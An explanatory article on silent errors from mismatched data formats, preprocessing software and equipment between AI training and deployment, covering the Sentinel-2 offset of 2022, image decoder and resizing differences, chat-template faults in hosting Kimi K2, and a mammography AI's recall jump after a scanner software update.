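# Data-format and equipment mismatch between AI training and use, and the silent errors it causes

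## How an input reaches a model, and why a mismatch raises no error message

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. People then apply the function to new material without changing the weights. One kind of instrument recorded the training examples, one program wrote them to files, and one piece of code turned the files into arrays of numbers. In use, the scanner, software version, file format or data-preparation step may be different. The model then receives different numbers for the same patient, page or field, and its answer may change.

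The result can be a silent error, a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no error message. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, contrasts such errors with the failures of ordinary software, which often crashes or displays a message. Ordinary software can also fail silently, however. The same chapter describes a fault at Facebook in which a conventional program occasionally read the size of a valid file as zero, and entries went missing from a database. In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019) use the phrase "silent errors" for the mistakes that image models make on some wrongly prepared pictures while appearing to run normally, and add that these errors are difficult to debug.

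### From the object to the decision

Satellite mapping is a convenient example because most of its steps are public. Sentinel-2, a European Space Agency (ESA) mission, photographs the Earth's land about every five days in 13 bands of visible and infrared light. Suppose a model uses these images to decide whether a field has a dense crop.

The chain starts with the object, here the field, which can itself differ between training and use. For example, a model trained on European wheat may be applied to tropical rice. Next, the sensor records reflected light, and its viewing angle can also differ. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, that the same ground yields different values at the edge of the imaged strip than directly below the satellite. In a hospital, the counterpart would be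 a scanner from another manufacturer.

Raw readings go through further processing before anyone sees an image. Many instruments do this internally. For Sentinel-2, a program on the ground estimates and removes the effect of the atmosphere, and a new version of that program can change the output even when the sensor stays the same. The program then writes reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back, to a file as a whole number. In the simplest case, this number is the fraction multiplied by 10,000. The file's metadata, which describe how to read it, contain the scaling rule a user needs to recover the fraction. This rule can change from one file to the next.

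The next step is curation, in which a team selects, converts, cleans and labels files to build a training set. The team may mix files written under different rules. It may also take most of its positive examples from one source, and the model can then learn to use traits of that source's files as a shortcut to the label.

Preprocessing turns each file into the numbers that the model receives, through decoding, resizing, colour conversion and scaling. *PRUE* (Muhawenayo, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that trace farm field boundaries, notes that some programs divide Sentinel-2 values by 10,000 and others by 3,000, so a stored value of 3,000 becomes either 0.3 or 1.0. Software can also misread dates. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which describes a model that summarises a year of satellite images for each place, reports that the developers' software mishandled the time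 codes of images taken on 1 January. This produced divergent outputs and visible bands in the maps of the affected years.

The same model weights may run on a different software framework or numerical library, and Li and colleagues list both among the factors that can affect accuracy. The last step applies the decision threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. The threshold was usually set for the original equipment, and a new site may need a different one.

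### One object, two inputs

Write s for the object, f for the trained model and g for everything between them, from the sensor to the preprocessing. Developers fit f on inputs

x = g_train(s),

but in use the same object reaches the model as

x' = g_use(s).

The model computes f(x'), but its users take the answer to be f(x). The mismatch changes the output by f(g_use(s)) − f(g_train(s)). The object and the model are the same in both terms, so any difference comes from g. Recording the same object on two devices (a paired scan) measures this difference directly. Muhawenayo and colleagues apply the same idea to preprocessing alone. They score a model on images prepared as in training, score it again on the same images prepared in other plausible ways, and average the absolute differences.

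Real instruments also add noise, so one object does not give exactly the same x twice. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) therefore describes the problem with probabilities. Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, X is the image and Y is the label. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), the distribution of images that a given anatomy produces. The paper's examples include changes in the scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol. *RadEdit* (2023), a study that edits medical images to stress-test models, also includes the scanner's software. Population shift is a change in P(Z), for example towards older patients. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y | X), for example when experts start labelling the same image under a different policy.

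The right response to a change in the results depends on its cause. If a clinic's patients have become older and sicker, a rise in positive findings may be correct and need no adjustment. If a new scanner renders every image brighter, the same rise may be an error that requires converting the images or setting a new threshold. If the labelling policy has changed, somebody may have to recheck the labels.

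*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies acquisition shift as a type of covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of the inputs. The classification is correct, but covariate shift also includes a change of patients, so statistics computed from the images alone may show a shift without showing whether the acquisition or the patients changed.

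Software engineers use a related term, training-serving skew, for any difference between how inputs are prepared in training and in use. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes it as a discrepancy between training and production values, and names separate offline and online code as one source. Jain, in *Structured Error Analysis*, gives an example from telephone networks. A fault-prediction model trains on five-minute averages from which engineers have removed errors and gaps. The live collector treats missing samples differently and closes its five-minute window a few seconds early. The result is named mean_utilization_5m in both programs. Jain writes that nothing raises an error and accuracy quietly drops.

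How common this skew is depends partly on how it is defined. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), a review of practitioners' experience, calls it common and says that many teams lack support for detecting it, a problem reported in 7 of the review's 50 sources. But the review's definition also includes gradual change in the data themselves, so the figure does not isolate errors in data preparation.

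### Why the model answers anyway

Before a model runs, the software checks the size of the input array and the type of number in it, because the arithmetic cannot proceed if either is wrong. Li and colleagues note that the program stops with an error when the input dimensions are wrong. The software does not check what the numbers mean. The main models in the field-boundary study take two images of each place, one from planting time and one from harvest, each with four bands. If someone stacks the harvest image first, the input still has eight layers of the right size and type, so it passes the check. When Muhawenayo and colleagues tested this swap on an earlier baseline model, the overlap between predicted and true field areas changed by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

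A classifier will return a label for practically any array that passes the check. Its last layer typically computes a score z_k for each class k and converts the scores with the softmax formula,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Softmax takes the exponential of each class score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are always positive and add up to 1, whatever the input. Even an image of random static gets a label. The output can be "none of these" only if the designers added it as a class or built a separate test.

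People often read the largest p_k as the model's confidence, but it does not necessarily fall when the input is wrong. It depends on the gaps between the class scores, which roughly reflect how far the input lies from the boundary between classes. It does not measure how far the input lies from the training data. A distortion can therefore move an input well past the boundary and leave the confidence as high as before, or higher.

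A good test score before release also offers little protection. Developers usually prepare the test images the same way as the training images, so the score measures how well f works with g_train, not with g_use. Sialelli and colleagues warn that a difference in preprocessing can lead to silent failure with a "plausible-looking map". They say that only comparing the finished map with independent reference data can expose such a failure.

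### The Sentinel-2 offset of 2022

On 25 January 2022, ESA introduced version 04.00 of its Sentinel-2 processing software. ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products* confirms that stored values have been shifted by a constant since then. This constant appears in the metadata as BOA_ADD_OFFSET, with an initial value of −1000 for all bands. The minus sign can be confusing because the stored values are 1,000 higher than under the old convention, and users add −1000 to undo the shift.

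The offset was added so that files could keep negative pixel values from very dark surfaces. Jan, in *[INFO] Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, a post on ESA's user forum by a technical manager of the mission, explains that noisy pixels there sometimes have such values. The old software forced them into the permitted positive range and so lost information. Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, a notice from a regional data hub, warned users before the change of a high risk to their processing streams.

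*Changes in band data after 25 Jan 2022*, another thread on the forum, spells out the conversion:

reflectance = (stored value + BOA_ADD_OFFSET) / quantification value,

where the quantification value is typically 10,000. Even the brackets matter. A participant in Jan's thread pointed out that the product specification printed the formula without them, and on a literal reading a stored value of 1,300 would become 1,299.9 instead of 0.03.

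Green leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared (NIR) light, so analysts often use the vegetation index (NIR − red)/(NIR + red). The field has a red value of 300 and a near-infrared value of 3,000, so its index is 2,700/3,300, or 0.82. The new file stores these values as 1,300 and 4,000. If the user forgets to subtract the offset, the index becomes 2,700/5,300, or 0.51.

The offset cancels in the numerator but is added twice in the denominator, so the false index equals the true one multiplied by (NIR + red)/(NIR + red + 2,000), where NIR and red are the original values. The proportional loss is largest where the ground is dark, so adding a fixed amount to the index afterwards does not repair it. An index of 0.51 is plausible for a field, so it attracts no attention.

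A false input can reverse a classifier's answer and slightly raise its stated confidence. Suppose a hypothetical classifier computes the probability of a dense crop as 1/(1 + exp(−20(index − 0.67))). It returns "dense" with a probability of 95% on the correct index, but "sparse" with a probability of 96% on the false one.

Users saw changes of this kind. One user in the thread on band data found reflectances about 0.1 higher than before, which matches 1,000 divided by 10,000. In *NDVI values are low after Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes in Jan 2022*, Partha reported vegetation indices for 2022 that were 0.1 to 0.2 lower than in 2019–2021, mostly over Brazil and the United States. Someone replied on the forum that the new offset was the probable cause. A user who wrote to Jan had set an index threshold for bare ground from fieldwork and could not apply it to the new files. These are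 individual reports without controls for weather or season, but the changes are in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

The opposite mistake is to remove the offset twice. ESA has since reprocessed the whole archive, so the date of a photograph no longer shows whether its file contains the offset. Sialelli and colleagues tell users to check the processing version in the metadata, and warn that some data platforms have already removed the offset. In the example, subtracting the offset a second time gives values of −700 and 2,000 and an index of 2.08. Non-negative reflectances can't produce an index that high, so a range check would catch the error. But if the program also sets negative values to zero, the index becomes 1.0 and passes the check. According to the guide, a wrong scaling convention "produces no error when applied incorrectly, only a shifted input distribution".

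Two conventions can also end up in one training set. TerraMesh is a public collection of more than nine million samples for training large Earth-observation models. In *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, nilsleh split some of its Sentinel-2 images at the changeover and found that the later images had averages 722 to 966 lower, depending on the band. *EO-VAE* (2026), a paper on a model that encodes images from several satellite sensors, describes the same two groups. A forgotten offset would make the later images brighter, so the gap could instead come from a correction applied twice to the later files, or omitted from earlier files that ESA had already reprocessed. Differences between the places photographed may also contribute. nilsleh suspects that the mixture harms models trained on it, but does not measure the effect.

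There is little evidence of harm to trained models. *baseline change.ipynb*, a tutorial for Microsoft's Planetary Computer archive, states that a model trained on the old files will give incorrect results on unadjusted new ones, but it includes no figure. Muhawenayo and colleagues come closest to providing one. In a column headed "Brightness", they report average changes for their baseline model of 0.05 in area overlap, from a starting value of 0.68, and 0.04 in object F1, from 0.39. (Object F1 combines the share of predicted fields that are real with the share of real fields that the model finds.) Training on images of varied brightness reduced both changes to 0.00. The column appears to show their preprocessing test, which covers other scale factors as well as a missing offset, so the effect of the offset alone is unknown.

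### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Most medical studies of mismatch report other measures. Suppose ten people have a scan and four of them have a disease. The model gives the four people with the disease scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.42, and the six without it scores of 0.65, 0.45, 0.38, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The decision threshold is 0.50. Then a new scanner raises every score by 0.15.

| | Original scanner | New scanner |
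|---|---|---|
| Cases above the threshold | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Non-cases above the threshold | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Specificity | 83% | 50% |
| All people above the threshold | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it never reduces sensitivity and never raises specificity.

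The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The ten people form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one case and one non-case, and the case scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. The new scanner adds the same amount to every score, so the order within each pair and the AUC stay the same. But three more of the ten people are now above the threshold, two of them healthy. A screening programme's recall rate, the share of people it calls back for further tests, can therefore change sharply while the AUC does not change.

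## The same model behind different input software: image decoders and chat templates

The Sentinel-2 offset changed the numbers inside the files. A mismatch can also arise when the file stays the same but two programs turn it into different numbers. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly with photographs. Language models have a similar problem with the software that turns a conversation into input.

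### From a JPEG file to pixels

A JPEG file stores a picture as a mixture of wave patterns rather than as pixels. The program that writes the file separates the picture into brightness (Y) and two colour signals (Cb and Cr), cuts each signal into blocks of 8 × 8 values, and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then rounds the amount of each pattern and compresses the results.

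A decoder reverses these steps. It unpacks the amounts and adds the patterns together with the inverse discrete cosine transform. For a block of N × N values, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, give the formula

f[m, n] = Σ_k Σ_l α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk / 2N] cos[(2n + 1)πl / 2N].

F(k, l) is the amount of one pattern, k and l are the numbers of half-waves it has in the two directions, and f[m, n] is the resulting value at one pixel. The factor α(k) is √(1/N) when k is 0 and √(2/N) otherwise.

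In theory, this step has one correct result for every block. But it takes up most of the decoder's computing time, so some libraries use a faster version that gives slightly different values. Li and colleagues point out that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit, and that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, defaults to a fast version on some systems and an accurate one on others. The same program can therefore read the same file differently on two computers.

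The decoder then converts brightness and colour signals to red, green and blue. Li and colleagues print the formulas from two common image libraries, Pillow (also known as PIL) and OpenCV. For red they are:

Pillow: R = Y + 1.402 (Cr − 128)

OpenCV: R = Y + 1.403 (Cr − 128)

For a pixel with Y = 100, Cb = 128 and Cr = 174, Pillow's formula gives a red value of 164.492 and OpenCV's gives 164.538, which round to 164 and 165. The green and blue values are the same in both. No one could see this difference, but it changes the model's input.

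Decoding chips also add variation. According to *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment software, many of them output a video format called NV12. NV12 stores a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for every four pixels, so it needs 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. Converting to such a format and back also loses information through rounding. For example, the standard formula converts a grey pixel of 103 to a brightness code of 104, which the reverse formula converts to a grey of 102.

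### Shrinking the picture

Most image classifiers accept only one size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software has to shrink the photograph first. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single old pixel for each new one. Bilinear resizing averages the four nearest old pixels, weighted by distance. Area resizing averages all the old pixels that the new one covers.

Suppose a program has to shrink these 16 pixels to one:

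```
200  200  200  200
200   20   60  200
200   60  100  200
200  200  200  200
```

The result depends on both the method and the library:

| Method and library | Pixels used | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, OpenCV | Top left corner | 200 |
| Nearest neighbour, Pillow | Third row, third column | 100 |
| Bilinear, OpenCV | The four in the centre | 60 |
| Bilinear, Pillow | All 16, with more weight on the centre | 152 |
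| Area, OpenCV | All 16 equally | 165 |

The two bilinear results differ because Pillow calculates each output pixel from a wider neighbourhood of pixels when it shrinks a picture, and OpenCV does not. The name of a method is therefore not enough to reproduce it. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues used nearest-neighbour resizing to reduce a synthetic black-and-white image from 6 × 6 pixels to 3 × 3. Pillow returned an all-black picture and OpenCV an all-white one. Ordinary photographs differ much less because their neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

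Resizing can also squeeze a rectangular picture into a square, which matters where the shape itself is the finding, as in ultrasound.

### Swapped colours, wrong number ranges and missing crops

A mismatch in colour order changes an image much more than a rounding error does. OpenCV returns a pixel's colours in the order blue, green, red, while TensorFlow and PyTorch models usually expect red, green, blue. If nobody reverses the order, a lemon-yellow pixel with red, green and blue values of 240, 220 and 50 reaches the model as light blue. In *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018) expected this error to make models misclassify mainly objects that people recognise by colour, such as lemons.

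The same group later measured the effect in *MLModelScope* (2020). Dakkak, Li and colleagues ran six well-known classifiers on the whole validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and changed one preparation step at a time. Swapping red and blue lowered accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is right, by 11 to 14 percentage points. A version of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 77.38% to 63.21%. The model was still right on most photographs, so a developer who tries only a few may not notice the error.

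Omitting a crop did less damage. For example, the standard preparation for the classifier Inception-v3 cuts out the central 87.5% of the picture before resizing it. When Dakkak and colleagues left out the crop, the six models lost between 0.14 and 2.01 points. (The paper's text mentions losses of up to 7.5 points, but its table of results supports only the smaller range.)

Another common fault is a wrong number range. Files store colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some models are trained on colours rescaled to between −1 and 1, and others on colours rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a model trained on the −1 to 1 range receives an image in the 0 to 1 range, white is still 1, but black is 0 instead of −1. In the model's training data, 0 was medium grey, so the picture is in effect washed out.

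Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXRAY*, compared these faults on Android phones. They loaded test photographs from the phone's storage instead of the camera, so that every run used the same pictures, and introduced one fault at a time. In order of severity, the losses in classification accuracy were:

| Fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
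| Wrong number range | up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Most of these models had seen rotated or flipped pictures in training, but a quarter turn still did the most harm.

The ranking partly depends on the task. For models that locate objects in a picture, swapped colours or a wrong range lowered the score by up to 4%, while a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1%. Speech-recognition models performed much worse when the software scaled the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) differently from training.

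The mildest faults may last the longest, because a developer will probably notice a loss of 30% in the first trial but can mistake a loss of 2% for the usual gap between a test set and real use. Intel's support page *Inference Results Diverge When Compared with Local Environment and OpenVINO™ Model Server* describes a case of this size. A user ran the same object-detection model in two places and got about 86% locally and 88% from a model server. Intel concluded that the two copies had apparently received different inputs, and supplied new preparation code for both. The user could not have told from the two percentages which copy had the right input.

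### The SysNoise benchmark

SysNoise was the first systematic attempt to measure such differences across many models and tasks. Researchers from the company SenseTime and two universities trained each model with one software setup, then tested it with others without changing the weights. The tests covered four decoders, 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and a conversion to the video colour format and back.

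ResNet-50 classified 76.39% of the ImageNet test images correctly with its original input software. Using a different decoder lowered its accuracy by 0.98 percentage points. Changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst, and changing the colour conversion lowered it by 0.09. All the differences in the benchmark together lowered it by 3.95 points, which made ResNet-50 less accurate than ResNet-34, a smaller model, with its original software.

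Two other models had far larger drops. MCUNet, a tiny model for microcontrollers, lost 9.97 points from a starting accuracy of 63.40%. A version of the object detector Faster R-CNN lost 10.67 points from a starting mean average precision (mAP) of 37.36. mAP is a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector finds objects, names them and places boxes around them.

However, these totals also include differences that have nothing to do with the input. Some arise inside the model. For example, many image models contain pooling layers, which summarise small windows of the picture. The number of windows along one side is

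(W − K + 2P)/S + 1,

where W is the width of the layer's input, K the width of the window, P the padding at the border and S the step between windows. In ResNet-50, (112 − 3 + 2)/2 is 55.5. Software that rounds this down gets 56 windows, and software that rounds it up gets 57. The extra row and column contain values that never occurred in training. *SysNoise* also counts changes in numerical precision and in the way a model enlarges its internal maps.

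Other differences arise after the model has run. Programs that turn a detector's output into boxes follow different conventions on whether to add 1 to the width and height. This difference alone lowered the Faster R-CNN model's score by 2.39 points.

Adding up the separately measured losses, with the worst resizing method in each case, gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributes:

| | ResNet-50 | MCUNet | Faster R-CNN |
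|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 76.39 | 63.40 | 37.36 |
| Loss from decoding, resizing and colour | 2.76 | 9.93 | 3.27 |
| Loss from calculations inside the model | 1.30 | 0.05 | 4.90 |
| Loss from the output stage | not tested | not tested | 2.39 |
| Sum of these losses | 4.06 | 9.98 | 10.56 |
| Loss measured with all differences together | 3.95 | 9.97 | 10.67 |

Nearly all of MCUNet's loss comes from the input, and most of that from resizing. For the detector, the input accounts for only about a third of the loss. These shares are approximate because the effects interact. For example, converting ResNet-50 to 8-bit numbers caused a loss of 0.06 points on its own but 1.09 points when added to other differences.

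The 0.98-point decoding gap may reflect a difference between DALI and all the other libraries. The SysNoise classifiers were trained on images prepared by DALI, which comes from the chip maker Nvidia. In their earlier study, Wang and colleagues had found that Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg gave accuracies within 0.04 points of each other, while DALI's differed from theirs by 0.7 to 2 points. DALI also resized the SysNoise training images, so part of the gap may come from resizing. But the other three libraries are not always interchangeable. In another experiment in the earlier study, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images.

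Larger models usually lost less. In the RegNetX family, the loss from decoding fell from 1.63 points for the smallest model to 0.61 for the largest. Swin Transformers, a newer design, lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points from decoding but about 1 point from the colour conversion, which hardly affected the older designs.

### Training on several decoders, and adapting during use

*SysNoise* also reports a simple remedy that Wang and colleagues tried. During training, the program picks a decoder or resizing method at random for each image instead of always using the same one.

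A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.57% on test images resized the same way, but 72.09% on images resized with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. With mixed resizing methods in training, its accuracy stayed between 75.79% and 76.44% across all six methods, at most 0.4 points below that of a model trained and tested on the same method. Training with mixed decoders reduced the standard deviation between three decoders to 0.065 points, compared with 0.36 for the most consistent model trained on a single decoder, with no loss of accuracy.

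But the test used the same decoders and resizing methods as the mixed training. It therefore shows that a developer can prepare a model for known software, but not that the model would work well with a library released later.

Test-time adaptation, which lets a model adjust itself during use without labels, generally increased the losses. The version in *SysNoise*, called TENT, changes the model so that its predictions on the new images become more decisive. On ResNet-50, the average loss rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points for a changed decoder and from 0.75 to 4.67 for resizing. The loss from colour conversion rose from 0.09 to 3.78 points. Only the colour losses of some vision transformers improved, by 0.2 points or less. *SysNoise* suggests that the original shift may be so small that the adaptation does more harm than the shift. This seems plausible, because more decisive predictions are not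 necessarily more correct.

Adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading images, made one ResNet-50 less sensitive to resizing but reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by 19.2%. General methods of varying the training images helped with some differences but not others.

### Vision-language models

Nearly all of these measurements come from classifiers and detectors designed before 2023. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures with text, use the same kinds of decoding and resizing, but there is less evidence about them.

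*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) examines test questions that refer to marked points in an image. The researchers kept the questions the same but saved the images at several JPEG quality levels that people can hardly tell apart. The ranking of models on one task from the BLINK benchmark changed considerably, even for closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that questions about marked points need finer visual detail than questions about general content. However, rankings can change a lot when models have similar scores, so a different ranking does not mean that any model became much worse. The experiment also changed the image files rather than the decoder.

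*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) tests a different risk, that resizing can make two different pictures identical. For example, the pixel pairs (100, 100) and (80, 120) both become 100 if resizing averages them, but become 100 and 80 if it copies the first pixel. The researchers built image pairs that became identical after a particular model's resizing step, and succeeded in all 24 attempts on four additional processing systems. No model can distinguish the images in such a pair, because the difference is lost before the model runs.

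Each pair the researchers compared across the two libraries, Pillow and torchvision, matched under only one resizing method. A question about the difference between two pictures could therefore be answerable at one host and impossible to answer at another. These images were artificial, however. When the researchers tried to hide a solid band in 200 natural photographs, they produced no exact matches, because the added pattern would have pushed some pixels outside the 0–255 range. The study shows that such collisions can happen but doesn't show that they are common.

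### Chat templates

A language model receives a sequence of whole numbers. Each number stands for a token, which is a word, part of a word or a special marker. A conversation is a list of messages from participants such as the user, the assistant and external tools. A small program called a chat template joins the messages into one text and inserts special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn starts and ends.

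The model learned one arrangement of these markers during training. If the software omits or misplaces a marker, the result is still a valid sequence of tokens, and the model continues it. As with swapped colour channels, the software accepts the input even though its format differs from the one the model learned.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Several companies may then host the same model under the same name, each with its own serving software. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a well-documented example.

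Moonshot created a test of how well other hosts reproduce the tool calls of its own service. A tool call is a structured request that another program can carry out, such as a web search for a given phrase. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for an adapted version, the test sends the same conversations and tool descriptions to each host and compares the responses with those of the official service.

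vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports what happened when a developer ran the test on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests. The published model on vLLM produced 218. The developer traced the shortfall to three faults.

The most important problem was a missing marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker to the end of the input only if the serving software turns on an option for it. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted the option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. The input therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of answering. When the developer built the complete input separately and sent it straight to the model,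 most of the failures disappeared.

The second fault affected conversations that contained an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list's programming notation, including the brackets and quotation marks, into the conversation.

The third fault concerned tool-call labels. Labels for Kimi K2 should have the form "functions.search:2", but some conversations contained labels from other systems, such as "search:2". The model sometimes copied the shorter form, which vLLM could not interpret, so vLLM discarded a tool call that was otherwise correct. Moonshot's service avoids this problem by rewriting old labels before they reach the model.

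After the corrections, the number of valid tool calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text. Another 318 calls were invalid, many of them to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's official service prevents such calls with an additional component that is not part of the published weights, and vLLM lacked it even with the right template.

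A simple server health check would have missed all of this, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests finished without a technical failure both before and after the corrections.

### Formatting faults, sampling settings and numerical precision

When a hosted model performs worse than the original, users often suspect that the host has reduced the model's numerical precision to save money. A model's weights are usually 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. A host can round them to 8 bits or fewer, which saves memory and speeds up calculation. For example, if the 8-bit version can only represent steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Rounding changes the model itself, whereas a template fault changes only its input.

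Precision can't explain the vLLM case, because the number of valid tool calls rose more than fourfold when the developer repaired the formatting but kept the same model and serving program. The final test included all the corrections, so it does not show how much each contributed, but the trial with the separately built input suggests that the missing marker was the main cause.

Direct tests of precision have often found smaller effects. *SysNoise* tested language models from the OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, on four sets of short language tasks. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed accuracy by at most 0.16 points, and switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers changed it by at most 0.48. The less precise version sometimes scored slightly higher.

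These are older models on short tasks, and errors may accumulate over a long answer. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* therefore includes mathematics problems with long solutions in its wider set of tests for hosts. Moonshot says these problems reveal losses from reduced precision that short tests hide, but it does not publish the size of the losses.

A badly written low-precision program can reduce accuracy much more than rounding does. Qiu and colleagues found that converting four image models to 8 bits changed their accuracy by about 3% in either direction when the phone ran them correctly. But the accuracy of another model, MobileNet v3, fell to 0% in its 8-bit version. They traced the problem to the layers that calculate averages by comparing the values after each layer with those of a reference version. The same comparison can distinguish errors in preparing the input,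 where the values already differ at the model's input, from errors in the model's calculation, where they first differ at a later layer.

Sampling settings, which control how much randomness a program allows when it picks the next token, are a third possible cause. Moonshot AI reports that wrong settings explained a significant portion of the unusual benchmark results users had sent in. It fixed the settings on its own service, and further tests then found widespread differences between that service and other hosts.

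One published comparison shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from the outside. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tested a later version of the model, K2 Thinking, on 15 November 2025. The model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one, and 1,703 on the service run by the hosting company Fireworks. Every call on Fireworks had a valid format, so a check of the format alone would have missed that the model called tools about 13% less often there than on Moonshot's standard service.

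The gap between Moonshot's two services suggests that small differences can arise by chance or from minor technical choices. The gap at Fireworks is larger, but the count does not show whether it comes from the template, the precision or something else. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests by selling access to the model, and it uses its own service as the standard. A difference from that standard therefore justifies investigation but does not prove that the host made an error.

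## Breast screening after a change of mammography machine or its software

The evidence on new mammography machines and software updates comes mostly from comparing how many women a model flags before and after the change. A developer can test image software directly by running one file through two programs, but breast screening seldom allows such a comparison because a woman normally has her X-rays taken on only one machine.

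A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years and usually takes two images of each breast. Two trained readers assess the images, and in many centres a third reader or a panel decides when the two disagree. Roughly 1 woman in 100 turns out to have cancer. AI products typically combine the four images into one score and recommend recall when the score reaches a decision threshold.

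### The Aberdeen study

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested one of these products, Mia, on past examinations from NHS Grampian, the health service for the Aberdeen region. Mia, from the London company Kheiron, gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. The researchers used 55,916 examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, after leaving out the 3.9% that Kheiron's instructions exclude.

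All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and the researchers knew of no differences between them when they began. The version of Mia stayed the same throughout. Kheiron had set the threshold in advance at 0.1117 and ran the model without seeing the diagnoses. University staff analysed the results in a secure system that Kheiron could not access.

Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, and *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation on 275,900 mammograms. Mia's calibration had included an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but nobody had yet evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions.

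Mia ranked the Aberdeen women well, with an AUC of 0.95 for cancers found by screening, but its preset threshold was far too low for these images. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 26,671 women (47.7%), whereas the readers recalled 5.0%. Its sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity only 52.7%. About 1 in 61 of the women Mia flagged had a cancer found by screening, compared with 1 in 6 of those the readers recalled.

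### A jump on a different date for each machine

Kheiron then received 16,204 examinations from the same screening service, with their outcomes, to calculate a threshold for Aberdeen. Only some of them were among the 55,916 in the study. The company chose the value p that minimises

|TPR(p) − 1 + FPR(p)|,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus the specificity. The expression therefore equals the gap between sensitivity and specificity, and the rule picks the threshold at which the two are closest. The result was 0.2938.

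When the researchers applied this threshold and tracked the recall rate over time, the rate rose suddenly on each of four machines, at a different time on each, and did not return to its old level. There was no new version of Mia that could explain the rises. A change in the women attending was also an unlikely cause, since it would have had to happen abruptly and separately at each machine.

Medical images normally use a format called DICOM, in which each file begins with a header containing metadata such as the machine's model and software version. These headers provided the explanation for the rises, which coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The study's computer code gives estimated update dates of September 2016 for one machine and February, March and May 2019 for three others. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not receive the update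 during the study.

| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Because the machines were updated on separate dates, this is strong evidence of an acquisition shift, even without paired scans. But it depends heavily on the machine updated first, which had run the new software for 31 months by the end of March 2019. Two others had run it for only one or two months.

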